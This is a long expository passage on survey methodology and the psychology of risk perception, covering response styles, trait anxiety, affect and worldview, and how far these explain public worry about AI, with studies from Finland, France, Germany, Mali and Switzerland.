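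If opinions are also related, the two sources combine. When a response style accounts for a share s of the variance and the opinions themselves correlate at t, the observed correlation is s + (1 − s)t. The Finnish average of 0.4 would therefore be consistent with a style share of 15% and a real correlation of 0.29. (The 15% is invented.)

Saal and Puustinen tested whether the answers reflected a habit of answering "likely" to everything. They fitted a second factor, uncorrelated with the first, and required all 14 risks to load positively on it, as they would if it represented that habit. The factor did not meet this requirement. It accounted for another 9.8% of the variance, but its loadings ran from −0.417 for fire to 0.556 for hybrid threats. They concluded that it was a statistical artefact and that a response style wasn't a major concern.

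This test can't support that conclusion. A high number meant more danger on all 14 questions, so a habit of choosing high numbers would raise all 14 answers together, which is the pattern the first factor shows. The first factor already includes any such habit before the second enters the model, and the data can't separate that habit from a real tendency to see danger everywhere.

Their second factor may also deserve more attention than they gave it. Fires, traffic accidents, and accidents at work and at leisure all have negative loadings on it, while hybrid threats, social polarization and a breakdown in the running of society have the largest positive ones. Some Finns seem to worry more about threats to society than about accidents that might happen to them. War and nuclear disaster don't fit this pattern, since their loadings are slightly negative. Even so, AI would presumably be closer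 to hybrid threats than to fires on this factor.

The method that Saal and Puustinen adapted works best with a balanced questionnaire, in which about half of the statements are worded in the opposite direction. A survey might ask people whether they agree that AI will make their lives more dangerous and, several questions later, whether they agree that it will make their lives safer. A worried person should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. The researcher can then fit one factor for opinion, with positive loadings on one half of the statements and negative loadings on the other, and a second factor for the tendency to agree, with positive loadings on all of them.

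Researchers can also ask questions in the same format about subjects unrelated to danger, such as films or food. If people who give hazards high numbers also give films high numbers, the connection probably comes from a habit of choosing high numbers. Some of the connection could reflect real feelings, as enthusiastic people may feel more strongly about everything, so subtracting all of it risks overcorrecting.

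Another approach is to remove each person's overall level, either by subtracting their average rating from each of their answers or by asking them to rank the hazards instead of rating them. This removes number habits entirely, but it also removes general risk sensitivity, so Carla and Ana from the earlier example would come out identical. The subtraction also distorts what is left, because each person's adjusted answers have to add up to zero. With 14 questions that were equally correlated to begin with, every pair would end up with a correlation of −1/13, or about −0.08, whether the original correlation was 0.2 or 0.6.

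Polling companies mostly check for the crudest distortions in how people answer. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes 143,459 interviews that Gallup conducted in 140 countries and territories in 2025. Respondents filled in the questionnaire themselves on the web only in China, where Gallup looked for "straight-lining", or repeatedly choosing the same answer down a long list, and removed those respondents where it thought this appropriate. It also flagged anyone who finished in less than a third of the median time. These checks catch people who aren't reading the questions, but not a conscientious respondent who gives a moderate risk an 8.

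The best protection against mistaking a habit of choosing high numbers for worry is a measure from outside the questionnaire. Near Schiphol, worry rose with calculated aircraft noise levels, and the habit can't explain this because those levels don't depend on how people answer. The contrast between matching and non-matching annoyances is also useful, because the habit would have raised all of those correlations equally. Both checks are evidence that part of worry is specific to each hazard, but they don't show how much of the general part is habit. For the Finnish survey, there is no good way to tell.

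There is also some evidence that critical people can be selective. Van den Berg and colleagues cite an older study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, who found that people who tended to criticize their surroundings gave more varied ratings to different aspects of them than uncritical people did. This suggests that someone with a high average rating may still be judging each item separately.

### Beliefs that lead to one another

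Even if people's answering habits did not affect their ratings, a general factor would not have to be a personality trait. Worries can correlate because one leads to another. A Finn who comes to expect war has good reason to expect cyberattacks, power cuts and medicine shortages too, and would rate all four as more worrying without being generally prone to worry.

Saal and Puustinen lean towards this kind of explanation. They suggest that people make sense of an unfamiliar risk by comparing it with risks they already recognize, so seeing one hazard as probable can make others seem more or less probable.

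*Ignorance Is Bliss* (2024), a peer-reviewed book chapter, examines 14 risks from the same Finnish survey series. It models them as a network in which each perceived risk connects directly to some of the others, instead of looking for a common factor behind the answers. No single risk held the network together, but expectations of severe environmental catastrophe and of pandemics had the most potential to change the rest.

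A factor model and a network model can often reproduce the same correlations about equally well, so researchers can't choose between them on fit alone. But the models make different predictions about how worries change. If a disposition produces the correlations, reassuring people about pandemics should leave their other worries unchanged, whereas if the worries reinforce each other, it should also reduce at least the most closely connected ones. Both analyses use surveys that each person answered only once, so they can't show which model is right.

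The network analysis suggests that the general tendency is weaker in people who have experienced a danger themselves. Their assessments of risks were more fragmented and were related in small clusters, while the assessments of people without such experience were more uniform. If the same is true of AI, a general sense of danger should influence answers about it more among people who have never used it than among the programmers and illustrators whose work it has already changed.

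## How much trait anxiety explains

Anxiety predicts ratings of risk surprisingly poorly, even though it seems the obvious explanation for why some people rate nearly every hazard as dangerous. It is better at predicting some kinds of pessimism, mainly about harm to oneself. For AI, estimates of the variance it explains range from almost none to about an eighth, partly because researchers count different things as anxiety.

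### A mood and a disposition

State anxiety is how anxious a person feels now, and trait anxiety is a lasting disposition to feel anxious. A usually calm person can still be terrified in a dentist's waiting room. If state anxiety affected answers to an AI poll, the results would depend partly on how people were feeling when they were polled. If trait anxiety affected them, the same people would give worried answers whenever they were asked.

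The standard questionnaire is the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which the psychologist Charles Spielberger and two colleagues published in 1970. It has 20 statements for state anxiety and 20 for trait anxiety, each rated from 1 to 4, so both scores run from 20 to 80. For state anxiety, people rate how well statements such as "I feel calm" describe them at that moment. For trait anxiety, they rate how often similar statements are true of them, from almost never to almost always. Researchers reverse the scores for the calm-sounding statements.

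Trait scores are fairly stable. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss tasks* cites an average correlation of 0.88 between a first and a second test. It also cites a finding that people with depression score higher on the trait half than people with anxiety disorders do. *Underlying structure and measurement invariance by sex of the state trait anxiety inventory*, a study from Ecuador, repeats the criticism that some of the statements also measure depression. The trait score therefore mostly shows how often someone feels bad. This matters little here, because a gloomy temperament would fit the dispositional reading as well as a nervous one.

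Much of the research on AI uses substitutes for measures of trait anxiety. One is neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions such as worry and irritability, which is one of the five broad traits in the most common model of personality. Another is the GAD-7, a screening questionnaire for anxiety disorders on which people rate how often seven symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks. It therefore measures something between a temporary state and a stable trait.

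### Ten kinds of hazard in France

The most useful test for hazards in general is a French study, *Personality Correlates of Risk Perception* (Bouyer, Bagdassarian and colleagues, 2001). Its 363 volunteers included 102 students on a risk management course, and the rest were mostly well-educated people aged 16 to 78. They rated 141 hazards, 86 from an earlier questionnaire by Slovic's group and 55 new ones, from 0 for no risk to 10 for extremely severe risk. Average ratings ran from 1.16 for bottled mineral water to 9.34 for chemical weapons. The volunteers also answered ten items from Spielberger's inventory, five on state anxiety and five on trait anxiety.

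The team sorted the hazards into ten groups by which ratings rose and fell together from person to person. They then tried to predict each person's score on each group from age, gender, education, risk training, worldview and the two kinds of anxiety. They report the results as betas, where a beta is the expected change in the score, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

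| Group of hazards | Beta for state anxiety | Beta for trait anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday products (hair dye, computer screens) | 0.11 | none |
| Pollutants | 0.11 | none |
| Public transport and energy production | −0.10 | none |
| Outdoor activities | 0.12 | none |
| Psychotropic drugs | none | −0.13 |
| Sex, drugs and deviance; domestic hazards; urban violence; medical care; weapons | none | none |

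"None" in the table means that the predictor made no statistically significant contribution. State anxiety predicted perceived risk for four groups of hazards, but in one of them, which included nuclear power plants, more anxious people saw less risk. Trait anxiety predicted it for only one group, and people with a more anxious disposition rated the drugs in that group (antidepressants, sleeping pills and tranquillizers) as less dangerous. Bouyer and colleagues had suggested in advance that this might happen because anxious people may be taking those drugs.

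Even these results may be partly luck. Two kinds of anxiety and ten groups of hazards make 20 tests, and about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Five passed, but none passed the stricter 1% threshold. The pollutants result is also odd, because before the team adjusted for the other predictors, people with higher state anxiety rated pollutants slightly lower (a correlation of −0.08).

The largest simple correlation between trait anxiety and any of the ten groups was 0.12, which is less than 2% of the variance. Age was a much better predictor. It predicted nine of the ten groups, with betas of up to 0.26. All the predictors together explained between 2% and 12% of the variance, depending on the group.

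Measuring anxiety with only five statements is imprecise, which weakens correlations. The full 20-statement trait scale typically has a reliability of 0.89, which implies an average correlation of about 0.29 between statements. By the reliability formula from the previous section, five such statements would have a reliability of about 0.67. Dividing the correlation of 0.12 by the square root of 0.67 corrects for the imprecision and gives 0.15, which still explains only about 2% of the variance.

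The rating procedure could have hidden more of the link between anxiety and perceived risk. The volunteers first circled their answers in black pencil, then revised them in red to spread the ratings across the whole scale. This helps people distinguish between hazards, but it also pushes someone who thinks everything is dangerous to give a few low numbers. It may therefore have removed some of the general tendency to see danger that anxiety was supposed to predict.

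Some of that tendency remained, since all ten groups correlated positively with each other, at between 0.11 and 0.76. Two broader factors summarized them, one for risks that people choose to take and one for risks imposed on them. Neither factor correlated significantly with either kind of anxiety. This fits Sjöberg's finding that general risk sensitivity has little to do with being fearful.

Bouyer and colleagues concluded that people's ratings are stable judgments that deserve their full weight in public policy. The small betas are better evidence for this than one of their other arguments, which doesn't support it. They point out that strong egalitarians and their opposites differed by less than half a point in how they rated pollutants, while ratings of different pollutants differed by as much as five points. But Ana and Carla, in the first section's example, also agreed that AI was far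 riskier than cycling, and Carla's higher ratings still had nothing to do with AI.

Earlier studies disagreed even on the direction of trait anxiety's effect. In some that Bouyer and colleagues review, people with higher trait anxiety expected more damage from floods, earthquakes or a nuclear accident. Another study found no relation between anxiety and expectations of a nuclear waste disaster, and another found that anxious people were less inclined to expect a flood. In the nuclear accident study (Mehta and Simpson-Housley, 1994), the beta was 0.03 for anxiety and 0.35 for gender.

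Trait anxiety may have more to do with concern than with estimates of risk. Navarro, Simpson and de-Man (1987), in *Anxiety, Locus of Control and Appraisal of Air Pollution*, tested 100 residents of Santiago, Chile, and found that trait anxiety was related to their concern about air pollution and to how many precautions they took against it. Awareness of the hazard depended instead on how far people felt in control of their lives. AI polls measure concern more often than estimates of probability, so anxiety may affect their results more than it affected the French ratings.

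### What anxious people overestimate

Clinical psychologists have good reason to expect a stronger link, because overestimating danger is central to their theories of anxiety disorders. Laboratory experiments support these theories. In a typical experiment, volunteers see a series of pictures, some of which come with a mild electric shock. People who fear spiders or snakes overestimate how often the shock came with pictures of those animals, even though it was equally likely with every kind of picture.

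Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk?*, separated the chance of meeting the thing one fears from the chance that something bad will come of it, which much of the earlier research had combined. They surveyed 630 German speakers online about spiders, snakes and everyday causes of worry. More fearful people expected worse outcomes in all three areas, most strongly for their own particular fear, but did not think they were more likely to meet what they feared. Three-quarters of the sample were women and many were recruited through psychology departments, so the exact figures may not apply to the general public.

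The clinical evidence is mixed. Hengen and Alpers mention a small questionnaire study in which patients with anxiety disorders judged risks much as other people did. Both groups overestimated rare dangers and underestimated common ones. In another study, people with claustrophobia exaggerated only the risks related to their fear.

*The relationship between risk perception, anxiety and paranoia* (So, Chau and colleagues, 2024) reports a community survey of 445 adults in Hong Kong, a sample closer to the sort of people who answer polls. Participants rated how likely 15 unpleasant and 10 neutral events were to happen to them and how much harm each would do. The researchers also measured symptoms of anxiety and paranoia and removed the overlap between the two.

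People who were more anxious thought the unpleasant events were more likely (a correlation of 0.24) and more harmful (0.30). They rated the neutral events no differently from anyone else, whereas a habit of picking high numbers should have raised their ratings of both kinds of event. People who were more paranoid did rate everything higher, including the harm that neutral events would do (0.33).

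So and colleagues surveyed 296 of these people again three months later. Those who had been more anxious at the start rated the unpleasant events as more harmful, even after the researchers controlled for their original ratings. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they also controlled for depression, so general low mood may have been responsible.

Anxiety therefore seems to affect what people expect to happen to themselves, especially how bad they think it will be. It has much less effect on how dangerous they consider railways or pesticides. If the same holds for AI, anxiety should affect people's answers more when they are asked whether they will lose their own jobs to AI than whether AI is good for society. None of the AI studies described below tests this directly.

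### Anxiety and opinions of AI

The first good evidence on AI comes from the 2015 Chapman Survey of American Fears, a national random sample. *“You’re fired,” says the robot* (McClure, 2018) used its 1,541 respondents to study "technophobes", people who fear robots, AI and technology they don't understand. By McClure's definition, they made up 37% of the sample. The survey also asked about worrying, sleep, restlessness and feelings of dread, and technophobes had 95% higher odds than other respondents of being unable to stop or control their worrying.

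Odds that are 95% higher can make the connection sound stronger than it is. The odds of something are the number of people it applies to divided by the number it doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of the other respondents couldn't control their worrying. Their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds 95% higher would be about 0.49, which corresponds to 33% of technophobes. Most technophobes would still be able to control their worrying, and a fifth of the other respondents would not.

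An odds ratio also converts into an approximate correlation, if one assumes that a smooth range of worry lies behind the yes or no answers. The natural logarithm of 1.95 is 0.67. Multiplying it by √3/π gives the distance between the average technophobe and the average other person, which is d = 0.37 standard deviations. With a share p of the sample in one group, the correlation is

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

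For p = 0.37, the correlation is about 0.18, or 3% of the variance. Sorting people into two groups loses information, so a full scale of technophobia would probably have given a correlation of about 0.22, or 5%.

This weak link supports McClure's remark that technophobes are not just generally fearful people. Baylor University's announcement also cites the finding that more than a third of respondents feared job-destroying technology more than they feared romantic rejection or public speaking. That argument is weaker, because an anxious person could rank their fears in the same order.

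The survey's four questions about robots and AI combine into a single score, which correlated at 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.23 with fear of unemployment. Loneliness has very little to do with technology, so the 6% of variation it shares with fear of robots and AI is a fair estimate of how much of that fear came from being a fearful person. Older respondents were slightly more afraid of robots and AI than younger ones, but less afraid of loneliness and much less afraid of unemployment, so the fears also belonged to somewhat different people. These figures come from a separate analysis of the same 1,541 people, so they don't independently confirm McClure's.

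Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave 298 American online workers several personality tests and a new 12-item scale covering what people think and feel about AI and how they intend to act. Half the items were favourable to AI and half unfavourable. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that more neurotic people would be more negative about AI. The correlation was in the expected direction but too weak to support the prediction, and it changed sign once they allowed for the other traits.

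Two other characteristics did predict attitudes. Agreeable people, who tend to be warm and trusting, were more positive about AI (a correlation of 0.22), and people inclined to believe in conspiracies were more negative (−0.22). Age, gender and nine personality measures together explained 14% of the variance in attitudes. Along with the Hong Kong results on paranoia, these correlations suggest that suspicion may matter more than nervousness. Even a calm person who distrusts governments and large companies already has a reason to object to a technology that large companies build.

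Stein and colleagues also have indirect evidence about state anxiety. Earlier in the project, 150 German students completed the scale twice, four to five weeks apart, and their scores correlated at 0.80. Passing moods, misread questions and real changes of mind together can therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in this group's scores.

Several recent studies have used translations of another questionnaire, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which scores positive and negative attitudes separately. *GAAIS-J* (2025) gives results for a Japanese version. In *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits* (2026), a study of 253 students in China, the more neurotic students were probably more negative about AI. Neuroticism correlated negatively with the negative-attitudes score, but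 in the original version a higher score on those items means fewer misgivings, and agreeable and open-minded students scored higher on them.

Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany online in January 2025, with quotas for age, sex and region. They compared people's scores on the AI Anxiety Scale with their answers to the GAD-7.

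| People surveyed | Disposition | Opinion of AI | Correlation | Shared variance | Share of the more anxious half who are also in the more negative half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 US online workers | Neuroticism | Negative attitude | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52% |
| Japanese respondents | Neuroticism | Negative attitude | 0.14 | 2% | 55% |
| 1,541 US adults | Uncontrollable worrying | Technophobia | 0.18 | 3% | 56% |
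| 253 Chinese medical students | Neuroticism | Negative attitude | 0.26 | 7% | 58% |
| 3,270 German adults | Recent anxiety symptoms | AI Anxiety Scale | 0.34 | 12% | 61% |

The last column is based on the assumption that both measures follow a bell curve. If anxiety had nothing to do with opinions of AI, the column would show 50% in every row. Even in the German survey, about four in ten of the more anxious half would be less afraid of AI than the typical person. Anxiety explains far less of the variance than people's ratings of other hazards, which could predict 36% to 48% of it in Finland and Fresno. Anxiety can therefore be only a small part of whatever makes some people rate everything as risky.

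Two further studies suggest that it matters which worry a researcher asks about and how much people use AI. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* (2026), more neurotic Chinese medical students were more concerned about data privacy and security, while more agreeable ones were less concerned that AI would make care less humane. In *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2025), Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues studied 704 Hungarians, mostly young women at universities. People who were frightened by the symptoms of anxiety, such as a racing heart, had more negative attitudes to AI. But the best predictor of attitudes, positive or negative, was how often people used AI.

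### What the AI Anxiety Scale measures

The German figure is the highest in the table, but it is easy to misread because of the scale's name. The AI Anxiety Scale measures anxiety about AI, not whether someone is an anxious person. People rate their agreement with 21 statements about AI from 1 to 7, for a total between 21 and 147. Wang and Wang developed the scale in Taiwan in 2019, and it is now widely used in this field.

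The scale isn't a good measure of AI worry in the pollsters' sense either. Eight of its 21 statements are about being afraid to learn, for example by finding out how an AI product works, taking a course on AI development or reading the instructions. Six are about dependence, laziness and job losses, four are about misuse, malfunction and loss of control, and three are about finding humanlike robots creepy or intimidating.

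An engineer might strongly agree that AI could be misused, cause various problems, get out of control, let robots become independent, replace people and take jobs (two statements mention jobs). If she strongly disagreed with the other 14 statements because she reads AI manuals for work and likes robots, she would score 63, below the German average of 69.6. By this scale, she would be less anxious about AI than the average German, despite her serious fears about it. Someone who chose the middle option for every statement would score 84.

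The four statements about misuse and loss of control are labeled "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking how much AI depends on the people who build and run it. The theory behind the scale is that such misunderstandings feed the fear. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), a psychiatric review, likewise defines the condition as stemming from insufficient understanding or control. But understanding AI well can also lead a person to agree that it might be misused. The scale has no question that would distinguish this person from a confused one, so a high score doesn't show ignorance.

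Retired Germans averaged 75.0 and full-time employees 65.9, although retired people have no jobs to lose to AI. Hajek and colleagues suggest that older people may be less familiar with AI, which would fit the statements about learning. Retired people could also be worried about their grandchildren's jobs, and we can't tell from a total score which explanation is right.

Totals from different studies are also hard to compare. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (Kahraman, Yüceler Kaçmaz and Akutay, 2026) pooled five studies of 926 healthcare workers and found an average of 59, with a margin of almost 19 points either way. Some of the studies used a shorter version with 16 statements, which gives a lower total for the same opinions.

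Response style may also have raised the scale's correlation with the GAD-7, because the scale's 21 statements are all worded in the same direction, as are the GAD-7's seven symptoms. The German results show a possible sign of this. The lowest-scoring tenth of respondents had totals of 22 or less, so they strongly disagreed with almost every statement. Some of them may have had no fear of AI, but others may have chosen the same answer each time without considering the statements.

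Hajek and colleagues compare their 0.34 correlation for AI anxiety with results for other fears. Climate anxiety correlated with general anxiety symptoms at 0.31, fear of war at 0.64 and anxiety about the coronavirus pandemic at 0.76. General anxiety symptoms therefore shared 58% of their variance with pandemic anxiety, but only about 10% with climate anxiety and 12% with AI anxiety. The studies used different scales and different people, so the exact differences mean little. Still, they show that some fears correlate strongly with general anxiety and that fear of AI does not.

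Some of the 12% may also reflect the reverse effect, in which AI makes people more anxious. The GAD-7 measures symptoms over the past two weeks, and a translator who has just lost her main client to a machine could well be sleeping badly and unable to stop worrying. She would score high on both questionnaires because of AI, even if she had always been calm.

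## Affect and worldview, and whether they discredit a worry

Feelings can affect what people tell a pollster about AI even if they aren't generally anxious. They may be having a bad day or dislike the idea of machines that talk. In psychology, affect means the quick sense that something is good or bad. Psychologists have changed people's feelings in experiments to see whether their judgments of risk change too. Worldview, a person's broad preference for how society should be ordered, is much harder to change in a laboratory, so most of the evidence about it is correlational.

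Critics of public opinion sometimes treat the influence of affect or worldview as a reason to ignore people's fears. Whether that is fair depends on how strong each influence is, and on whether a worry that comes from emotion or politics can still be a response to something real.

### Sad stories and unrelated risks

Sjöberg thought that dread follows from a judgment that something is dangerous. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested whether feelings can also influence judgments of danger. Students read short newspaper reports, and for some, these included a story about one person's death, for example from leukaemia or in a fire. The students then estimated how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occur.

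The story raised estimates about as much for unrelated causes of death as for similar ones, though Johnson and Tversky had expected it to affect mainly the similar ones. A sad story in which nobody died had the same effect, and a happy story lowered estimates by a similar amount. Someone who reads about a fatal fire has some reason to think fires are more common than they had assumed, but no reason to change their mind about homicide, so the students' mood must have changed their estimates.

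A bad mood could therefore raise a person's answers about AI, crime and tap water together, which would add to the general factor. But moods pass, so they can't explain differences between people that last for months. The effect also depends on the mood. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2000 that fearful people judged the future more pessimistically, while angry people judged it more optimistically, so someone angry at AI companies may underestimate the danger.

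### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

Feelings about the technology itself last longer than moods. In surveys, people who think a technology is risky tend to think it is not very useful, and vice versa. If people judged risks and benefits separately, they would probably see many technologies as both dangerous and useful, since few would put up with a dangerous technology that did nothing for them. Slovic and his colleagues explain the survey pattern with the affect heuristic, in which people base both judgments on their overall feeling about a thing. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* describes this as a mental shortcut that is quicker than weighing the pros and cons, especially when the question is complicated or the person is short of time or attention.

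Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested the idea in 2000 with nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They told people that a technology's benefits or its risks were high or low, then looked at how they judged the other. People who learned that a technology was very useful also judged it to be safer. The correlation between risk and benefit was −0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to −0.30.

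That interval allows for anything from 9% to 85% shared variance. It is about as wide as you would expect from twelve data points, which is the number of combinations of three technologies and four kinds of information. The correlation is therefore probably between group averages, not individual people. As in the early psychometric studies, averaging can make a relationship look much stronger than it is among individuals.

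The effect has held up in a larger test. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) reports two studies with enough participants to detect it reliably, and the negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit was again strong for all three technologies. The main exception was that people who learned a technology had few benefits did not judge it riskier. The studies also found some evidence that the relationship depended on people's mood at the time. If the same is true of AI, enthusiasm for it should make people less worried, but a person who finds chatbots useless won't necessarily find them dangerous.

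These experiments didn't show that feeling was the only link. Without any change of feeling, a person might conclude that a very useful technology is safer because it has probably attracted careful engineers and inspectors.

Answers to ordinary survey questions seem to reflect a good deal of affect. Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019), in *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception*, compared ways of measuring perceived risk across several kinds of hazard and concluded that it has several dimensions but largely reflects emotional reactions. A single general question, like those in most AI polls, may capture how bad the consequences seem and how people feel about them, but probably not how likely people think those consequences are.

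### Who fears what, and why

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed a different source of worry in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Under their cultural theory of risk, people choose what to fear according to the kind of society they want to live in. The theory sorts ways of life by how strongly people are bound to a group and how much rules and rank restrict what they can do.

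| | Few rules and ranks | Many rules and ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak group ties | Individualist | Fatalist |
| Strong group ties | Egalitarian | Hierarchic |

According to cultural theory, egalitarians should fear large technologies, because powerful organizations impose their hazards on everyone else. Individualists should see opportunities in the same technologies and worry more about regulation. Hierarchists should accept risks that the proper authorities have approved, and fear crime and disorder. Fatalists think they can do little about any of it. Wildavsky and the psychologist Karl Dake turned these descriptions into questionnaires around 1990 and reported that the answers predicted people's fears.

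The legal scholar Dan Kahan later replaced the four types with two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. His theory, cultural cognition, is mainly about how people judge facts. They tend to accept evidence that suits their group and find fault with evidence that doesn't. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Kahan and his colleagues found that people with the best scientific knowledge and number skills were the most divided along cultural lines about climate change, not the most worried about it.

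Sjöberg objected that worldviews explain very little, by his estimate 5% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. At that correlation, if egalitarianism and worry both followed a bell curve, about 57% of the more egalitarian half of the public would be in the more worried half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. His Fresno results and the French study by Bouyer and colleagues also support his objection.

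Defenders of the theory can accept these numbers and still think that worldview matters. With a correlation of 0.22, people 1.5 standard deviations above the average in egalitarianism would differ in worry from people equally far below it by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. That is enough to cause a political fight, even though a person's worldview would be a poor guide to how worried they are. Sjöberg's figure matters more for working out what an AI poll measures.

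### Worried farmers in Mali

Most of this research comes from rich countries. *Variability in Cross‐Domain Risk Perception among Smallholder Farmers in Mali by Gender* (Cullen, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) used a 2010 survey of 2,703 people in small farming households. Interviewers asked whether, in the past year, they had worried "not at all", "sometimes" or "all the time" about injuries at work, extreme weather, community relationships, debt, a lack of buyers for their produce, and conflict.

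The first principal component explained 47% of the variance, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that respondents differed mainly in whether they tended to be worriers. With six questions, 47% implies an average correlation of about 0.36. This is close to the Finnish figure, although the two groups led very different lives and faced very different hazards.

Worldview predicted worry in all six domains. The more strongly farmers agreed with the individualist statement that they didn't want anyone telling them what to do on their farm, the more often they worried about every item. Farmers who agreed that they couldn't avoid a misfortune meant to strike worried more about everything except a lack of buyers. The paper's abstract has both results backwards, but its tables and discussion agree with each other. On the three-point worry scale, farmers who completely agreed with the individualist statement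 scored a nontrivial 0.16 to 0.44 points higher than those who completely disagreed, other things being equal.

Individualist farmers worried more about nearly everything, although cultural theory expects individualists to be relaxed about most hazards. So did farmers who said they often discussed farming with other people, which is closer to the opposite outlook. Similarly, in *Explaining Chinese Reactions to COVID-19 During the Outbreak*, a survey in China, egalitarian and hierarchic views were both associated with seeing a greater risk to the country, although the theory treats them as rivals. When agreeing with opposite statements predicts the same worries, respondents may have a habit of agreeing or of choosing strong answers, and neither study rules this out.

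Worldview was also only a small part of what the Malian researchers measured. All 18 characteristics together, including age, health, education, income and livestock, explained between 8% and 17% of the variance in each worry. Adding the farmer's region raised this from 17% to 28% for conflict and from 12% to 21% for lack of buyers, but only from 8% to 9% for extreme weather. Where farmers live evidently explains some of the variation in their worries that their general outlook doesn't, and the actual risk of violence differed from place to place.

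### Conservatives and driverless cars

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether political outlook predicts attitudes toward AI itself. They first asked 400 American online workers how comfortable they would be relying on AI and how risky they thought it was. Social conservatism alone explained 1% of the variance in comfort with AI that diagnoses diseases, 4% for driverless cars and 2% for AI in general. More conservative people also saw more risk in the two specific uses, but not significantly more in AI in general.

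They then suggested that conservatives object to AI mainly when a mistake would be serious. In a second study, 417 people rated how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from diagnosing diseases to evaluating jokes. Conservatism predicted less trust in AI for the consequential tasks but was not significantly related to trust for the others. However, the beta for the consequential tasks was only −0.04, so conservatism explained less than 0.2% of the variance.

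A third study, with 502 people, found a larger difference. Conservatism predicted how risky people considered an AI driver (β = 0.27) but not how risky they considered AI that recommends music (β = 0.04). The second result is unsurprising, since a bad music recommendation does little harm.

Castelo and Ward think conservatives are more sensitive to threats in general, which would make their result a version of the dispositional reading. They also acknowledge that conservatives may distrust the companies that make AI, which many conservatives see as liberal. Someone who distrusts a company because of how it has behaved has a reason for their worry, which sensitivity to threats alone does not provide.

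Castelo and Ward tried twice, without success, to change people's minds about medical AI with arguments that appealed to values conservatives are supposed to hold, such as purity, tradition and loyalty. In an earlier study, the purity argument did no better than a fairness argument among conservatives and reduced support among liberals. In the last study, 188 conservatives gave almost identical support for medical AI whether the argument appealed to conservative values or to fairness (6.23 and 6.26).

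The direction of the results fits poorly with cultural theory, which expects egalitarians to fear technology more than others do. The pattern in the results may also be out of date, since Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, even if they differed on its particular effects.

### 5G in Switzerland

Studies that examine one influence at a time can't show which matters most. The psychologist Renato Frey tested several at once while Switzerland was introducing 5G mobile networks amid demonstrations and demands to halt the rollout. He published the research as *Psychological Drivers of Individual Differences in Risk Perception* and summarized it in *Schlussbericht* (Frey, 2021), his final report for the Swiss environment office.

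In November 2019, Frey surveyed 2,919 people online, with quotas for age, sex and language region. They answered with sliders from 0 to 100, and 65% put the risk of 5G above the midpoint. Most saw little benefit for themselves, but 61% saw some for society and 76% for the economy. 52% would have leaned against 5G in a referendum, and 90% wanted more research into its risks.

Frey divided the possible influences into beliefs and feelings about 5G and characteristics of the person. The first group consisted of dread, the sense that the risks are unknown, trust in the authorities that regulate 5G, and knowledge of the technology, both self-rated and tested. The second consisted of openness to progress, age, sex, education, occupation, and electromagnetic hypersensitivity, the belief that electromagnetic fields make one ill. He then averaged results across many versions of the statistical model,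 each with a different combination of predictors, so that his conclusions wouldn't depend on one arbitrary choice of predictors.

Low trust in the authorities was the strongest predictor of seeing 5G as risky, followed by dread and hypersensitivity. People who knew more about 5G, people who were more open to progress, and men all saw somewhat less risk. Unfamiliarity, which the psychometric paradigm traditionally pairs with dread, hardly mattered once the other factors were in the model. Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of whether people would accept 5G, vote for it or want stricter rules.

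Some of these relationships are nearly circular, since feeling helplessly exposed to a threat from 5G is almost the same as believing that 5G is risky. Trust is a more informative predictor, because a person can distrust regulators without having any opinion about radio waves.

Frey also asked the same people about nine possible health risks. He repeated the questions with a new sample in 2022 (Frey 2023, *Veränderungen in der Risikowahrnehmung von «5G» im Zeitraum von 2019 bis 2022*).

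| Health risk | Correlation with 5G, 2019 | Correlation with 5G, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 4G | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Vaccinations | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Air pollution | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Traffic | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Unhealthy diet | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Drinking | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Insufficient exercise | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Smoking | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Frey found almost no correlation between people's views of 5G and their views of smoking, drinking or exercise, though general risk sensitivity should have made all of these correlations positive and fairly large. Part of the reason may be that nearly everyone thinks smoking is very dangerous (the average rating was 88.8), which leaves little variation to correlate with. But that can't be the whole explanation, since ratings of smoking and drinking correlated at 0.57.

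People who trust health officials will rate the risk of smoking high and the risk of vaccines low, because officials tell them that smoking is deadly and vaccines are safe. In a German study for the Federal Office for Radiation Protection, BfS (2025), people who trusted the authorities and scientists saw less risk in mobile phone radiation but more in radon, which the same authorities warn householders about. The correlations were weak and the direction of causation was unclear, but a generally unworried temperament would have lowered both ratings.

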